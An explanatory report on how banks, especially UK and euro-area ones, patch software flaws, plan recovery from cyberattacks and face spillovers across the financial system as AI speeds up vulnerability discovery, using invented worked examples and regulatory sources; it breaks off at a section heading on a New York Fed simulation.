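On Tuesday, say, the bank decides that the flaw is urgent and installs the patch on a test copy of the server. Staff check that people can still log in and that the machine's other programs still run. Krebs (2026) noted in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that security teams often have to test updates individually for this reason. Someone with authority then approves the change. The bank installs the patch on a few live servers, watches them for a day, and continues with the rest, keeping the old version ready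 in case it has to revert. It then checks that the patch is on every machine.

Meanwhile, the bank can shield the flaw by blocking very long user names, restricting who can reach the login page, or turning the program off and having staff come into the office. A shield is quick to put up but less dependable than a patch, because the faulty code is still there and an attacker may find another way to trigger it.

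### Calculating the exposure window

The exposure window can be written as a subtraction:

**Exposure window = time to fix − time to exploit, or zero if the fix comes first.**

Both times start at the same moment, here the release of the patch. In the original example, the difference is seven days minus three, or four days. A working shield counts as a fix.

According to Mandiant, the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw after its patch was released fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. A bank that takes 30 days to install a patch would have finished about a month before the average attack in the earlier period, but would be exposed for 25 days at the 2023 average.

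If attackers start using a flaw ten days before the patch comes out, the time to exploit is minus ten days. A bank that takes a week to install the patch is exposed for 17 days, and one that installs it within an hour is still exposed for about ten. Faster patching cannot remove those ten days, so even a bank that patches quickly needs a plan for a breach.

The window also stays open until the bank has dealt with the last affected machine. If it patches 38 of its 40 servers by day seven but does not discover the other two until day 31, the window is 28 days. The average time to fix would be only about eight days, so a board that saw only the average could think the bank had responded quickly.

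### Old systems, change freezes and suppliers

Software that its supplier has abandoned may never get a patch. Banks keep such software because newer programs depend on it and replacing it is risky. Buch asked banks to replace or update these systems or, where that was not feasible, to protect them thoroughly with additional controls. For example, a bank might cut an old server off from the internet and let only one other machine connect to it. The server would still have the flaw, but an intruder would have to take over the other machine first to reach it.

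Change freezes also delay patches. Many companies suspend non-urgent changes to important systems at busy times, such as the weeks around Christmas or the end of the financial year, when an outage would do the most damage and fewer staff are around to repair it. If a supplier releases a patch on 18 December, the bank's freeze lasts until 4 January, and attackers need five days to build an exploit, the bank is exposed for 12 days even if it installs the patch as soon as the freeze ends. A freeze usually allows exceptions for emergencies, so the delay depends largely on how quickly someone agrees that the patch qualifies. Buch suggested that banks' change procedures should allow rapid fixes according to risk while keeping services stable. The FCA likewise named emergency change controls as a possible bottleneck.

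A bank may have to wait for a supplier to write a patch and, if the supplier also runs the software, to install it. Meanwhile, even a bank with excellent staff may be able to do nothing except shield the connection and call the supplier. Under the ECB's letter, banks remain "fully accountable" for risks from outsourced technology, and Buch suggested that they write arrangements for urgent fixes into their contracts. Some UK firms told the FCA that they were asking suppliers how they used AI to look for flaws, how they checked the results, and whether they could fix flaws quickly. A large bank can insist on answers, but a small one that buys a standard service may have to accept whatever it gets.

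### The backlog, and what ranking can do about it

So far the bank has had one flaw to deal with. In reality flaws keep arriving, and the number waiting follows from another simple formula:

**Backlog after t months = starting backlog + (arrivals per month − fixes per month) × t.**

A hypothetical bank starts with no backlog, learns of 400 flaws a month that are relevant to its systems, and can fix 300 of them. After one month 100 flaws are waiting, and after a year 1,200 are. Raising capacity to 400 a month would stop the backlog growing but would not reduce it. To clear it within the following year, the bank would need to fix 500 a month.

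If the bank fixed flaws in order of arrival, a flaw that arrived at the end of the first year would wait four months, because 1,200 flaws would be ahead of it and the bank fixes 300 a month. With an exploit available after five days, the exposure window would be about 115 days.

But if attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the bank's flaws, the share among all flaws recorded in 2026, they will exploit about 5.6 of the 400 new ones each month. The bank can fix more than 50 times that many, so it could fix all of them if it could identify them. The table assumes that the bank chooses 300 of the 400 new flaws to fix each month and never fixes the rest.

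| How well the bank ranks (invented example) | Dangerous flaws left each month | Dangerous flaws left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Puts every dangerous flaw in the 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts nine out of ten in the 300 | 0.56 | about 7 |
| Chooses at random | 1.4 | about 17 |
| Puts every dangerous flaw in the other 100 | 5.6 | about 67 |

The bank does the same amount of work in every row, so good ranking helps it more than a modest increase in capacity would. If it chose flaws at random, it would have to fix all 400 to match the result in the top row.

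The bottom row is deliberately extreme, but a bank could move towards it by relying on a bad rule. If it ranks flaws by severity score alone and attackers prefer to chain medium-rated ones, it will keep putting off the flaws they use. An analyst might also mistakenly mark the remote-access flaw as routine because the server holds no customer data. The flaw would then join the 100 that the bank does not fix, and stay there until somebody looks again or an intruder uses it.

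Ranking flaws is harder than the example suggests. Nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose. The 1.4% is a share of all recorded flaws, and the share could be higher for a bank that runs popular internet-facing programs. AI might also raise the share for everyone by making exploits easier to write. The bank also has to assess all 400 flaws each month to find the five or six dangerous ones. If AI doubled the monthly number to 800 and the exploited share stayed the same, the bank could still easily fix the 11 dangerous flaws, but its analysts would have twice as many flaws to assess.

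### How many fixes are arriving

Microsoft's patch counts are the best public indication of how much patching banks have to do, because nearly all banks use its software. Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, and a year ago it fixed about 100 flaws a month. The 2026 counts reported by the security journalist Brian Krebs include nearly 400 flaws (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 400 Security Holes*) and nearly 1,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*).

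| Month in 2026 | Flaws fixed | Critical flaws | Flaws already under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | nearly 200 | – | – |
| July | more than 570 | – | – |
| August | at least 398 | 42 | 1 |
| September | at least 974 | 113 | 2 |
| October | more than 1,400 | at least 78 | 1 |
| November | 1,093 | 63 | 1 |

Microsoft credits AI for the increase. The October batch alone was larger than Microsoft's total for 2020, its previous record year.

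The number of critical flaws has not risen as fast as the total, and it fell in both October and November. Microsoft calls a flaw critical if it lets an attacker take control of a machine with little or no help from its user. Leaving most of the other flaws for later is still risky for a bank, because 535 of the flaws in the November batch let an attacker who has got into a machine some other way gain the more powerful permissions they need.

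These totals overstate the number of installations each computer needs, because Microsoft combines many Windows fixes in one update. But this means a bank cannot easily install one urgent fix without the others, and if the combined update breaks an important program, the bank has to hold back all the fixes in it.

Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra recommended starting with the flaws that attackers are known to use. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a public catalogue of these, and by mid-October it had added only 26 Microsoft flaws in 2026. The advice is sensible for a team that is behind on fixes, and any bank can follow it at no cost. It won't protect the first victims, though, because a flaw enters the catalogue only after somebody has used it in an attack.

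Chris Goettl of Ivanti, which sells patching software, gave a breakdown of the year's exploited flaws that is useful for ranking them. About 44% were in devices at the edge of a network and in tools for managing computers or reaching them remotely. He thought this group, which includes the remote-access program in the example, needed more than patching. Roughly another 40% were in operating systems, browsers and similar software, where he thought continuous patching could close them quickly.

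#### Anthropic's public ledger

Microsoft can fix the flaws in its own programs, but much of the software that banks use also contains open-source code, often maintained by a few volunteers. The gap between finding and fixing flaws looks much wider for this code. In April Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to Mythos to look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs and keeps a public ledger of what it finds. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that the project had led to only 217 fixes after seven months.

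That count came from the security firm VulnCheck. According to its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the ledger contained 37,966 findings in early November. Since September Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Another 1,654 entries were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

Most of the 37,749 entries in the ledger were suspected flaws that no person had checked. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that in October the company's staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's criticisms with Anthropic's own figures and found that only some of them held up. It also notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly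 fix in their own products. The 217 recorded fixes therefore cover only one part of the project and are probably far below its total.

Still, the ledger supports what UK firms told the FCA: checking and fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Anthropic says its bottleneck is human capacity to check the findings. Its new scanning service may move some of that work elsewhere. VulnCheck reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports from the service did not describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws matter, so it has an interest in showing that finding flaws is not enough, but the curl figure suggests that volunteers can spend a lot of time on reports that lead to no repair.

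### What supervisors have asked banks to do

On 19 November the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA published non-binding "effective practices" on AI and cyber risk, along with draft guidance on how existing rules apply to cyber security (Shepherd, 2026, *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*).

The main recommendation, as Financial News reported, is to replace periodic patching with *exposure management*, in which a bank continuously looks for anything an attacker could use, including software flaws, wrong settings and gaps between its defences. It starts with the systems that face the outside world and works inwards. If a bank instead scans its systems once a month, a wrong setting goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average. That delay hardly mattered when attackers needed months, but the regulators now say that advanced AI can let attackers exploit a flaw within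 hours or days.

The regulators also encourage automatic patching where feasible, especially *hot patching*, which updates a program without interrupting the service. Hot patching would remove one common reason for delay, which is that banks wait for a quiet night to restart their servers.

The regulators are more cautious about using AI to find flaws. An advanced model can give different answers when it assesses the same system twice, so they want firms to validate its results. A bank should therefore not treat a clean scan of a patched server as proof that the patch worked. The regulators also want human oversight to be "capable of changing outcomes", which would exclude a manager who approves every recommendation without reading it. Boards should seek assurance that the bank's defences will work during an incident, not only that they are well designed.

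A survey by the Bank and the FCA suggests that firms are already paying attention. In it, 88% of respondents expected the cyber abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years, and 64% said that patching and handling flaws had gained the most management attention as a result. Neither figure measures whether firms now fix flaws faster.

Unlike the UK authorities, the ECB set a deadline. In her letter of 7 July, Buch told banks to submit an action plan by 31 October 2026. In the plan, each bank was to propose its own timetable for repairs and the staff and money it would need. The plans also had to be in line with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which is binding law. Buch also asked banks to deal "without delay" with weaknesses that inspectors had already found.

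Buch promised that after the deadline, each bank's supervisors would discuss its plan with it and monitor progress. The ECB would also compare all the plans, look for common problems, and share its conclusions with the banks. To free up staff for the work, it postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027. The delay is a small concession to banks, whose staff often have to both answer supervisors' questions about flaws and fix them.

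### When a patch causes the outage

Bailey warned in July that hurried patching could itself cause outages. That risk grows with the number of patches a bank installs, even if each one is as safe as before. Suppose, in another invented example, that one installation in 500 causes an outage. A bank that makes 50 installations a month will have an outage about every ten months, and one that makes 300 will have one roughly every seven weeks. If the second bank also cuts its testing and the failure rate doubles, the interval falls to less than four weeks.

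Banks can reduce this risk without going back to slow patching. They can install an update on a few machines first, which limits the damage if it is faulty, and keep the old version so they can undo the change. Both precautions are harder to maintain when automatic patching updates every machine at once, as the outages from CrowdStrike's faulty update showed in 2024. A bank that follows the regulators' advice on automation would be wise to keep some control over the order in which its machines receive updates.

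Results so far are discouraging for using AI-written patches to keep up with AI that finds flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to repair six serious and complicated flaws in real software. They varied the instructions, the quality of the information they gave the model, and whether it could check its work and try again. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved.

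Few patches passed. Some fixed only part of the flaw, while others subtly changed what the program did. The researchers, who work for the security company 1Password, concluded that highly automated repair was currently more likely to do harm than to fix known flaws, but they thought AI could still help if skilled engineers supervised it closely. They had chosen difficult flaws, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, so a current model could succeed much more often on ordinary flaws.

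Some of the AI-written patches passed their tests without removing the underlying cause, a failure that would be particularly dangerous for a bank. A bank that installed such a patch would record the flaw as fixed and might take down the temporary shield, leaving the remote-access server open to an attacker who tried a slightly different user name.

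## Planning for a breach: containing the attack and restoring service

Since faster patching cannot close every exposure window, some attacks will succeed, and simple multiplication gives the number a bank should expect:

**Breaches per year = serious attempts per year × share that succeed.**

Suppose a bank faces 100 serious attacks a year and stops 99% of them. It should expect one breach a year. If it improves its defences to stop 99.5%, it should expect one breach every two years, but if AI then lets attackers try twice as often, it should again expect one a year. The bank can also reduce the harm from each breach by planning for it.

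UK regulators wanted such plans long before frontier AI. In July 2018 the Bank of England and the FCA told boards to assume that their systems would be disrupted and to give more attention to back-up plans, as Insurance Journal (2018) reported. Many firms had no such plans at the time. Breeden's October 2026 warning rests on the same principle, but officials had changed their view of how often and how quickly firms would need their plans.

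Incident reports give this view some support. The FCA received 38 reports of cyber incidents in October 2026, its second-highest monthly total in five years, according to Colliander's *Cyberattackerna mot banker rusar* (2026). Financial News reported that this was 52% higher than the previous 18-month peak, in May 2025, which implies about 25 reports that May. But the one month with a higher total came before May 2025, about a year or more before Anthropic announced Mythos, so a high total is not necessarily due to frontier AI.

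### From detection to reconnection

The intruder who came in through the bank's remote-access program has reached the system that sends customers' payments. At midnight the intruder begins encrypting files there, and payments start to fail.

Staff notice the failures immediately, but they still have to *detect the attack* by working out that an intruder caused the failures, rather than a faulty patch or a broken disk. If they mistake the attack for an ordinary fault, they may try the usual remedy of switching to a duplicate machine that continuously receives a copy of the same data. By then, the duplicate may hold the same encrypted files.

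Somebody must then *decide whether to shut systems down*. At night, the duty engineer may be the only person who understands what is happening, and may be very reluctant to stop a bank's payments without permission. A good plan names the people who can give that order and their deputies, and lists the systems that the engineer may cut off without asking. Taking an active part in exercises markedly improves senior managers' decisions and communication during real incidents, according to FIN's *FCA publishes good practice examples from Cyber Coordination Group*. The FCA's *Cyber Coordination Group insights 2025* (2026) explains that this finding comes from discussions with firms in a programme of up to 140 members. Nobody compared practised managers with unpractised ones, but the claim is easy to believe because most managers will face this decision at most once in their careers.

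To *isolate* the intruder, staff close network connections, disable accounts and replace passwords. Anything they miss could leave the intruder a way in, but cutting off too much stops healthy services. In this case, turning off remote access also locks out the specialists who were going to help from home.

Meanwhile the bank tries to keep a minimum service running by other means. It might use a standby system, send payments through another provider, or have staff enter the most urgent ones by hand. Manual entry can work for a few hundred large payments but not for a million small ones. The Bank of England's 2024 cyber stress test found that wholesale payments, which financial firms make to one another, may be too complex and specialised to move elsewhere, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025).

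The bank then has to rebuild its systems from clean copies in the right order, because the payment system cannot start until the system that checks staff log-ins is working. Suppose the payments team has promised the board a rebuild in 20 hours, assuming log-ins will be available from the start, but the log-in team needs ten hours first. Restoring payments would then take 30 hours, but nobody has added the two estimates together. Assessing recovery plans across a whole organisation can reveal such mismatches in timing, staffing and priorities, according to MITRE (2023), a US non-profit research organisation. The US standards agency NIST also advises organisations to rank their systems by importance beforehand, so that their plans and tests are realistic.

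Once the machines are working again, staff must still check the data. If the last good copy was made an hour before the attack, it lacks the payments the bank sent during that hour, and the bank could send some of them twice if it simply restarts. Staff have to compare the restored accounts with the records of other banks and payment systems, and correct any differences before the bank can reconnect to other firms.

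### When the backups contain the intruder

Backups are most dependable against an attack that begins and ends quickly, because an intruder who has been inside the bank's systems for weeks may already have compromised the backups.

Suppose an intruder gets into a bank's systems on 1 March and the bank notices on 29 March. The bank keeps its nightly backups for 14 days, so the oldest dates from mid-March. Every backup therefore includes whatever the intruder had installed by then, such as a hidden administrator's account. If the bank restores one of them, it lets the intruder back in and may have to restart the recovery.

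Keeping backups for 60 days would preserve a clean copy from 28 February, but that copy would lack four weeks of payments. Until investigators find out when the intruder arrived, the bank will also be partly guessing which backup is clean.

Many firms use *immutable* backups, which nobody can alter or delete once written. This stops intruders from destroying the copies, which they often do to force a victim to pay a ransom. But an immutable backup also preserves any damage already in the system when the copy was made, such as a hidden account.

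A better approach is to treat programs and data separately. In a *bare-metal* rebuild, the bank starts with empty machines, installs its programs from trustworthy originals, and then loads the data. This removes the hidden account, though the bank must also fix the flaw in the remote-access program or the intruder can return the same way. But if the intruder changed some payees' account numbers on 10 March, the false numbers are part of the data, and only a comparison with outside records will reveal them. The FSB asked firms in 2020 how they avoided restoring affected data, so authorities knew about the problem well before Mythos.

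AI may help attackers strike faster or stay hidden longer. If an attacker goes from entry to destruction in one night, the bank has almost no time to respond, but last week's backup is still clean. An attacker who uses AI to search patiently for hiding places could contaminate months of backups. A bank can't choose which kind of attack it will face, so it needs both recent and old backups.

### Why other firms may refuse to reconnect

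A bank can finish its repairs and still be unable to make payments, because other firms have to agree to deal with it. Other banks have good reason to hesitate, since they cannot look inside the recovered systems. Reconnecting too early may let the intruder into their own networks, or lead them to accept genuine-looking payment instructions from a thief, while another day's wait would lead some customers to complain about late payments. Their managers would also find it much easier to explain a day's delay to their supervisor than a second breach.

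A suspected attack may be enough to keep firms disconnected from each other. According to A&O Shearman's *PRA thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025), participants in the test had to model suspected attacks on settlement (the final transfer of money or securities), as well as confirmed and longer ones, and consider the effects on confidence.

Banks can shorten the delay in reconnecting to a recovered bank by agreeing before an attack what proof of safety they will accept. This might include a report from outside investigators, confirmation that the bank has replaced the digital keys with which it signs payments, and a trial run with a few small transfers. Without such an agreement, each bank may wait for another to reconnect first. Until they reconnect, the recovered bank's customers don't benefit from its repaired computers, and service to customers is what counts under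 UK rules.

### What the UK rules require

The PRA's and FCA's operational resilience rules have applied since March 2022, according to TheCityUK's *Recommendations for the implementation of third party operational resilience*. They are binding and cover banks, building societies, many insurers, payment firms and exchanges, among others.

A firm must first identify its *important business services*. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) defines these as services to clients whose disruption could cause the clients intolerable harm, or threaten the stability of the UK financial system or the orderly operation of markets. Sending payments would normally qualify. The remote-access program would not, because it is a tool for the bank's own staff, but the bank must still know which important services depend on it.

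For each important service, the firm sets an *impact tolerance*, the most disruption the service could suffer before the harm became intolerable. The tolerance always includes a length of time and may include other measures. It is an outer limit, so a bank with a tolerance of 24 hours should aim to restore the service much sooner.

Firms then had until 31 March 2025 to map what each service relies on, test whether they could stay within its tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios, and make the investments they needed. Since the deadline, they have had to assess every year whether they can stay within tolerance. The board receives a written self-assessment covering how well the firm could recover and who is responsible.

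Each firm sets its own tolerances, so a bank could make the test easier by choosing a generous one. But under the definition, the bank must be able to justify its figure by the harm customers would suffer, and the FCA reviews firms' self-assessments. The largest firms must also consider how much disruption to payments the FPC would tolerate for the financial system as a whole, which may be less than they would choose for themselves.

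In March 2026, a year after the deadline and shortly before Mythos appeared, the FCA reported good progress. Firms had bought immutable backups, built standby data centres and gained assurance that they could recover within tolerance from severe but plausible disruption. But the FCA also recognised that many firms would find it "a complex challenge" to do so after a severe cyberattack or a major failure at a supplier. These findings are hard to reconcile, because the FCA itself called the 2025 attacks on Jaguar, M&S and the Co-op plausible scenarios that firms should be testing. If many firms would struggle to stay within tolerance after a severe cyberattack, they have yet to achieve what the rules were meant to secure.

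### The October 2025 effective practices

The rules limit disruption but leave firms to work out how to stay within that limit. On 20 October 2025 the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA published *Effective practices*, which gives examples of how firms were doing this. The three authorities recommended it to firms in their May 2026 statement.

According to Aslam (2025), in *Bolstering resilience*, the most mature firms had stopped measuring their tolerance for disruption by time alone and also counted the value and volume of the transactions affected, the number of users, and the types of payment. Under a time limit alone, a service counts as either working or not. The extra measures let a bank plan for a service that partly works and decide which payments should go first.

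Most of the recovery methods deal with contaminated systems. Firms were investing in immutable backups, testing bare-metal rebuilds, and choosing in advance which data to restore first, because restoring all of it could take too long. Many were also using a third site, separate from both their main systems and the usual duplicate, so that an intruder would be very unlikely to compromise all three at once. Some were testing whether they could switch to it. The firms with the best plans had also prepared what they would tell customers and regulators, and checked that they could still communicate if an intruder disabled their phones and email.

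Suppliers were the hardest part, because a bank often cannot see how well a supplier would recover, and can see even less of the supplier's own suppliers. The most mature firms required important suppliers to be as resilient as the firms themselves. If a supplier could not prove this, firms prepared to switch to another supplier or to their own systems, devised manual workarounds, or built the means to restore the service themselves in case the supplier lost the data.

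Lewis (2025), in *Regulators publish guidance on cyber response and recovery*, set out questions that the practices raise for boards, such as how sure the firm is that it can stay within its tolerances, whether its test scenarios are severe enough, and whether it has a clear plan for rebuilding systems and data. Directors should also ask when staff last carried out that plan, because a backup that nobody has ever restored may not work.

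The regulators took most of the examples from the self-assessments of large, complex firms, so the examples show what the best-prepared firms report about themselves and are poor evidence of what a typical bank could do.

### A payments service with a 24-hour tolerance

An invented bank has set a 24-hour tolerance for its payments service. When payments fail at midnight, staff need three hours to detect the attack, five to isolate the intruder, and 30 to rebuild the system. One step follows another, so:

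**Time to restore = 3 + 5 + 30 = 38 hours.**

The service returns at 2 p.m. on the second day, 14 hours too late. The table compares this plan with three possible improvements. The last column adds six hours for checking the data and persuading other firms to reconnect, time that banks can easily forget to count.

| Plan (invented example) | Detect | Isolate | Restore | Total | With six more hours |
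|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 3 | 5 | 30 | 38 | 44 |
| Faster detection | 1 | 5 | 30 | 36 | 42 |
| Prepared standby system | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| Smaller rebuild | 3 | 5 | 12 | 20 | 26 |

Faster detection saves only two hours. Even if the bank detected and isolated the intruder instantly, it would miss the limit, because the rebuild alone takes 30 hours. The standby system meets the limit comfortably. The smaller rebuild, in which staff restore only what urgent payments need, meets it only if the six extra hours are left out. Combined with detection in one hour, the smaller rebuild would take exactly 24 hours, with no margin for a mistake.

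This arithmetic understates the benefit of early detection because it keeps the rebuild at 30 hours however early the bank spots the intruder. An intruder with less time will usually damage fewer machines. If the bank had noticed the break-in at the remote-access server, before the intruder reached the payment system, it might have had nothing to rebuild. For the original plan, in which isolation takes until 8 a.m., 30 hours might be an underestimate, because an intruder as fast as the quickest AI run in the Zero Energy test could do a great deal of damage before then.

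The standby system would also serve many customers less well than the table suggests. Suppose the bank normally sends a million payments a day, worth £5 billion in total. Large business payments account for 10,000 of them and £4 billion of the value, and the other 990,000 are mostly wages, rents and bills. The standby system can handle 200,000 payments a day. If it takes the largest first, it will process more than 80% of the value but only 20% of the payments, leaving 800,000 unsent each day.

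If the tolerance were measured only in hours, the bank could report that it had restored the service by noon even though most payments were still waiting. A tolerance that included volume would account for that backlog. But if the tolerance measured only volume, the bank could meet it by sending 200,000 small payments while a business went without the one large payment it needed to stay open. The bank needs both measures, and probably a separate rule for urgent payments such as wages.

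### Breeden's question about stronger recovery

UK firms currently decide for themselves how to recover within their tolerances. In her June speech, Breeden asked whether authorities should require more. She compared the problem to a bank running out of money, when deposit insurance lets customers get their savings back. The largest banks must also issue debt that can absorb losses so that they can keep operating. She wondered whether a bank that had lost its computer systems needed something similar, and raised three possibilities.

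One was a system that would let an institution take over another's basic functions during a disruption. Her example was Power Banking, which Ukraine launched in 2022. Such a system could help customers even if their own bank was completely out of action. But Ukraine designed Power Banking for wartime power cuts, which do not falsify records. After a cyberattack, the bank that stepped in would need to know customers' balances without relying on the damaged systems, so somebody would have to keep a recent copy elsewhere in a form that other banks could use. The banks would also have to agree who would bear the loss if a balance was wrong.

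Breeden also suggested requiring key firms to have completely separate systems to switch to. In the invented example, such a system cut the recovery to 12 hours. This is probably the most expensive option, and "completely separate" is a demanding standard. If both systems run the same software, an intruder can use the same exploit on each, and if one constantly copies data from the other, it will copy false data too.

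She also suggested that firms should be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from bare metal. That would cost less than running a second system all the time, but customers would wait longer for service to return. The October 2025 practices show that some large firms already test such rebuilds and have separate sites, so a requirement would mostly make compulsory what those firms already do. However, a bank cannot arrange by itself for a competitor to take over its accounts.

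Seers (2026) reported that the Bank was considering whether banks needed such "enhanced recovery". Breeden herself said that authorities should consider it, and she called her suggestions "big questions". She gave no costs, timetable or list of firms.

The best argument for a requirement is that a bank does not pay the full cost of its own outage. Suppose, using invented figures, that a standby system costs £5 million a year and the bank expects to need it once in ten years, so each use costs £50 million. An outage without it would cost the bank £20 million, and its customers and other firms £80 million. The bank would lose money by building the system, although the bank, its customers and other firms together would save £50 million. A well-run bank might reasonably decide against it, and good advice would not change those costs. The case for a requirement depends on the real figures.

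### The consultation that opened in November 2026

The Bank, the PRA and the FCA published draft guidance on cyber security on 19 November and are consulting on it until 26 February 2027. It covers existing requirements on governance, operational risk, resilience and suppliers, and adds no new rules, according to Business Quarter. It therefore does not answer Breeden's question.

The guidance is likely to matter most to firms that both the PRA and the FCA regulate, such as banks, building societies and insurers. Shepherd reported that the regulators also advised payment firms, electronic money firms and recognised UK investment exchanges to follow it. Katharine Braddick, the PRA's chief executive, said regulators needed confidence that firms had strong controls and could "detect, contain and recover quickly from incidents". Like the May statement, the guidance could count against a bank after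 a long outage, but it cannot force a bank to buy a standby system.

Firms still have almost three months to object to the details. Any future proposal for fixed recovery times would face an objection that SIFMA, a US securities industry association, has already made (SIFMA, 2023). SIFMA separates recovery tasks whose length a firm can predict, such as copying a known amount of data, from those it can't, such as finding out what an intruder did. It argues that no firm can prove in advance that it will meet a single time limit in every kind of attack. A firm under pressure to meet a limit might also reconnect before its systems were clean, which could damage markets more than a longer outage.

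Reconnecting too early is dangerous, as the example of the contaminated backups shows. But SIFMA's argument is much weaker against a requirement to have certain equipment and skills than against a deadline. SIFMA wants firms to keep improving their ability to recover, and to shorten the predictable work so that more of the tolerance is left for surprises. The invented bank's standby system does this by cutting the planned work to 12 hours, which leaves another 12 for whatever the investigators find. The original plan exceeds the limit before anything unexpected happens. UK tolerances also differ from the single limit that SIFMA criticises, because each firm sets its own for each service.

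Cost is a fair concern for smaller firms, because most of the October 2025 examples came from large ones. A third data centre that a big bank can afford might take up much of a small building society's technology budget. The regulators said firms should consider their size, business model and role in the financial system when deciding what to adopt, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish effective practices on cyber response and recovery capabilities* (2025). Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said of the November consultation, "Our response shouldn't always be more rules." He added that firms had asked for clarity about what good cyber resilience looked like.

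These replies address the burden on small firms better than the risk to their customers, who need their wages as much as a large bank's customers do. Small firms could share the cost by paying one supplier to run a standby system for all of them. This would be far cheaper than each firm building its own, but an attack on that supplier could leave them all without a backup at once.

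## How an attack on one firm could spread through the financial system

An attack can hurt firms that the attacker never targeted, most obviously through a *common dependency*, which is a supplier, program or service that so many firms rely on that one failure affects them all. A standby system shared by many small banks would be one example. The effects can also spread through payments, when a bank that cannot send money leaves other banks short of it, and through a loss of confidence, when customers and lenders withdraw money because they cannot tell which firms are safe.

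### Common dependencies

Suppose 200 financial firms use the remote-access program from the earlier example, and an intruder breaks into the supplier instead of a bank. The intruder hides a few lines of code in the next update, which the supplier sends out as usual. Every firm that installs the update lets the intruder in, starting with the firms that patch fastest.

When somebody finds the hidden code, the firms that have not installed the update turn the program off too, because they cannot be sure that older versions are clean. All 200 firms call the supplier, whose engineers can help only a few at a time.

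According to UK Finance, the FPC thought in July that shutting down a shared service as a precaution could disrupt many firms at once, just as a breach could. The FPC's examples of common dependencies included, besides cloud computing, shared software components, telecoms, energy and frontier AI companies.

Moving to a shared supplier can make each bank more reliable but the financial system more fragile. Suppose ten banks run their own computers, and each has a 1% chance of an outage on any given day. If the outages are independent, all ten banks will practically never fail on the same day. If they all move to one cloud provider that is ten times as reliable, each bank's outages fall from one every 100 days to one every 1,000, so the move makes sense for each bank. But now all ten fail together about once every three years. No bank can see this risk in its own records, which is the main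 argument for having an authority examine suppliers across the whole system.

Suppliers caused a third of the technology failures that European firms reported in the first annual report under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). The ECB traced about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks to third parties and found that malicious acts made up a relatively small share of major incidents, according to *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (EconoTimes, 2026). The supplier figures don't measure how many firms each failure hit. The small share of malicious acts also means that most experience of serious disruption comes from accidents, such as the fault at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 that interrupted many services, including online banking at Lloyds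 and Halifax.

Financial firms are also coming to depend on AI itself. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The danger depends on two things the 53% figure doesn't measure: how many of those firms use the same supplier, and whether staff could do the work without the AI for a few days.

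### Payments and liquidity

Banks pay one another by moving *reserves*, the money they hold in accounts at the central bank. A bank does not keep enough reserves to cover all the payments it will send in a day, because it expects to fund some of them with payments it receives. A bank has *liquidity* if it has enough money on hand to make its payments when they fall due. It can run short of liquidity while remaining solvent.

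In a hypothetical example, four banks each start the day with £10 billion in reserves. Bank A normally sends £10 billion to B, £6 billion to C and £4 billion to D. B also sends £6 billion to C and £2 billion to D, and C and D pay each other. Each bank receives as much from every other bank as it sends to that bank, so it normally ends the day with the £10 billion it started with. Payments flow evenly through the day, and each bank wants to have at least £3 billion left at the close.

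One morning an attacker disables A's system for sending payments. A can still receive money, because the central bank credits its account without using A's computers. By noon the other banks have paid A £10 billion and received nothing from it, so A has £20 billion, B has £5 billion, C has £7 billion and D has £8 billion. The outcome then depends on how B, C and D react.

| Reserves at the close (£ billion, invented) | Normal day | Nobody reacts | B stops all its payments at noon | B, C and D stop paying A at noon |
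|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 10 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Bank B | 10 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Bank C | 10 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Bank D | 10 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

The four banks hold a total of £40 billion in every column, so no money has disappeared. If nobody reacts, A collects three quarters of it but cannot use it, while B starts the next day with nothing.

If B notices that money is running out and stops paying everyone, it protects itself, but C, which was counting on £3 billion from B that afternoon, falls below its minimum. C would have been fine if B had kept paying. B's response is called *liquidity hoarding*. If all three healthy banks know that A is the source of the trouble and stop paying only A, they all stay above £3 billion. A's customers do not receive the wages and house payments owed to them, but the shortage does not spread. The central bank could also lend B £3 billion overnight. This works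 well if B's only problem is a shortage of liquidity, and if it has assets to pledge and can still operate its own systems.

#### The New York Fed's simulation

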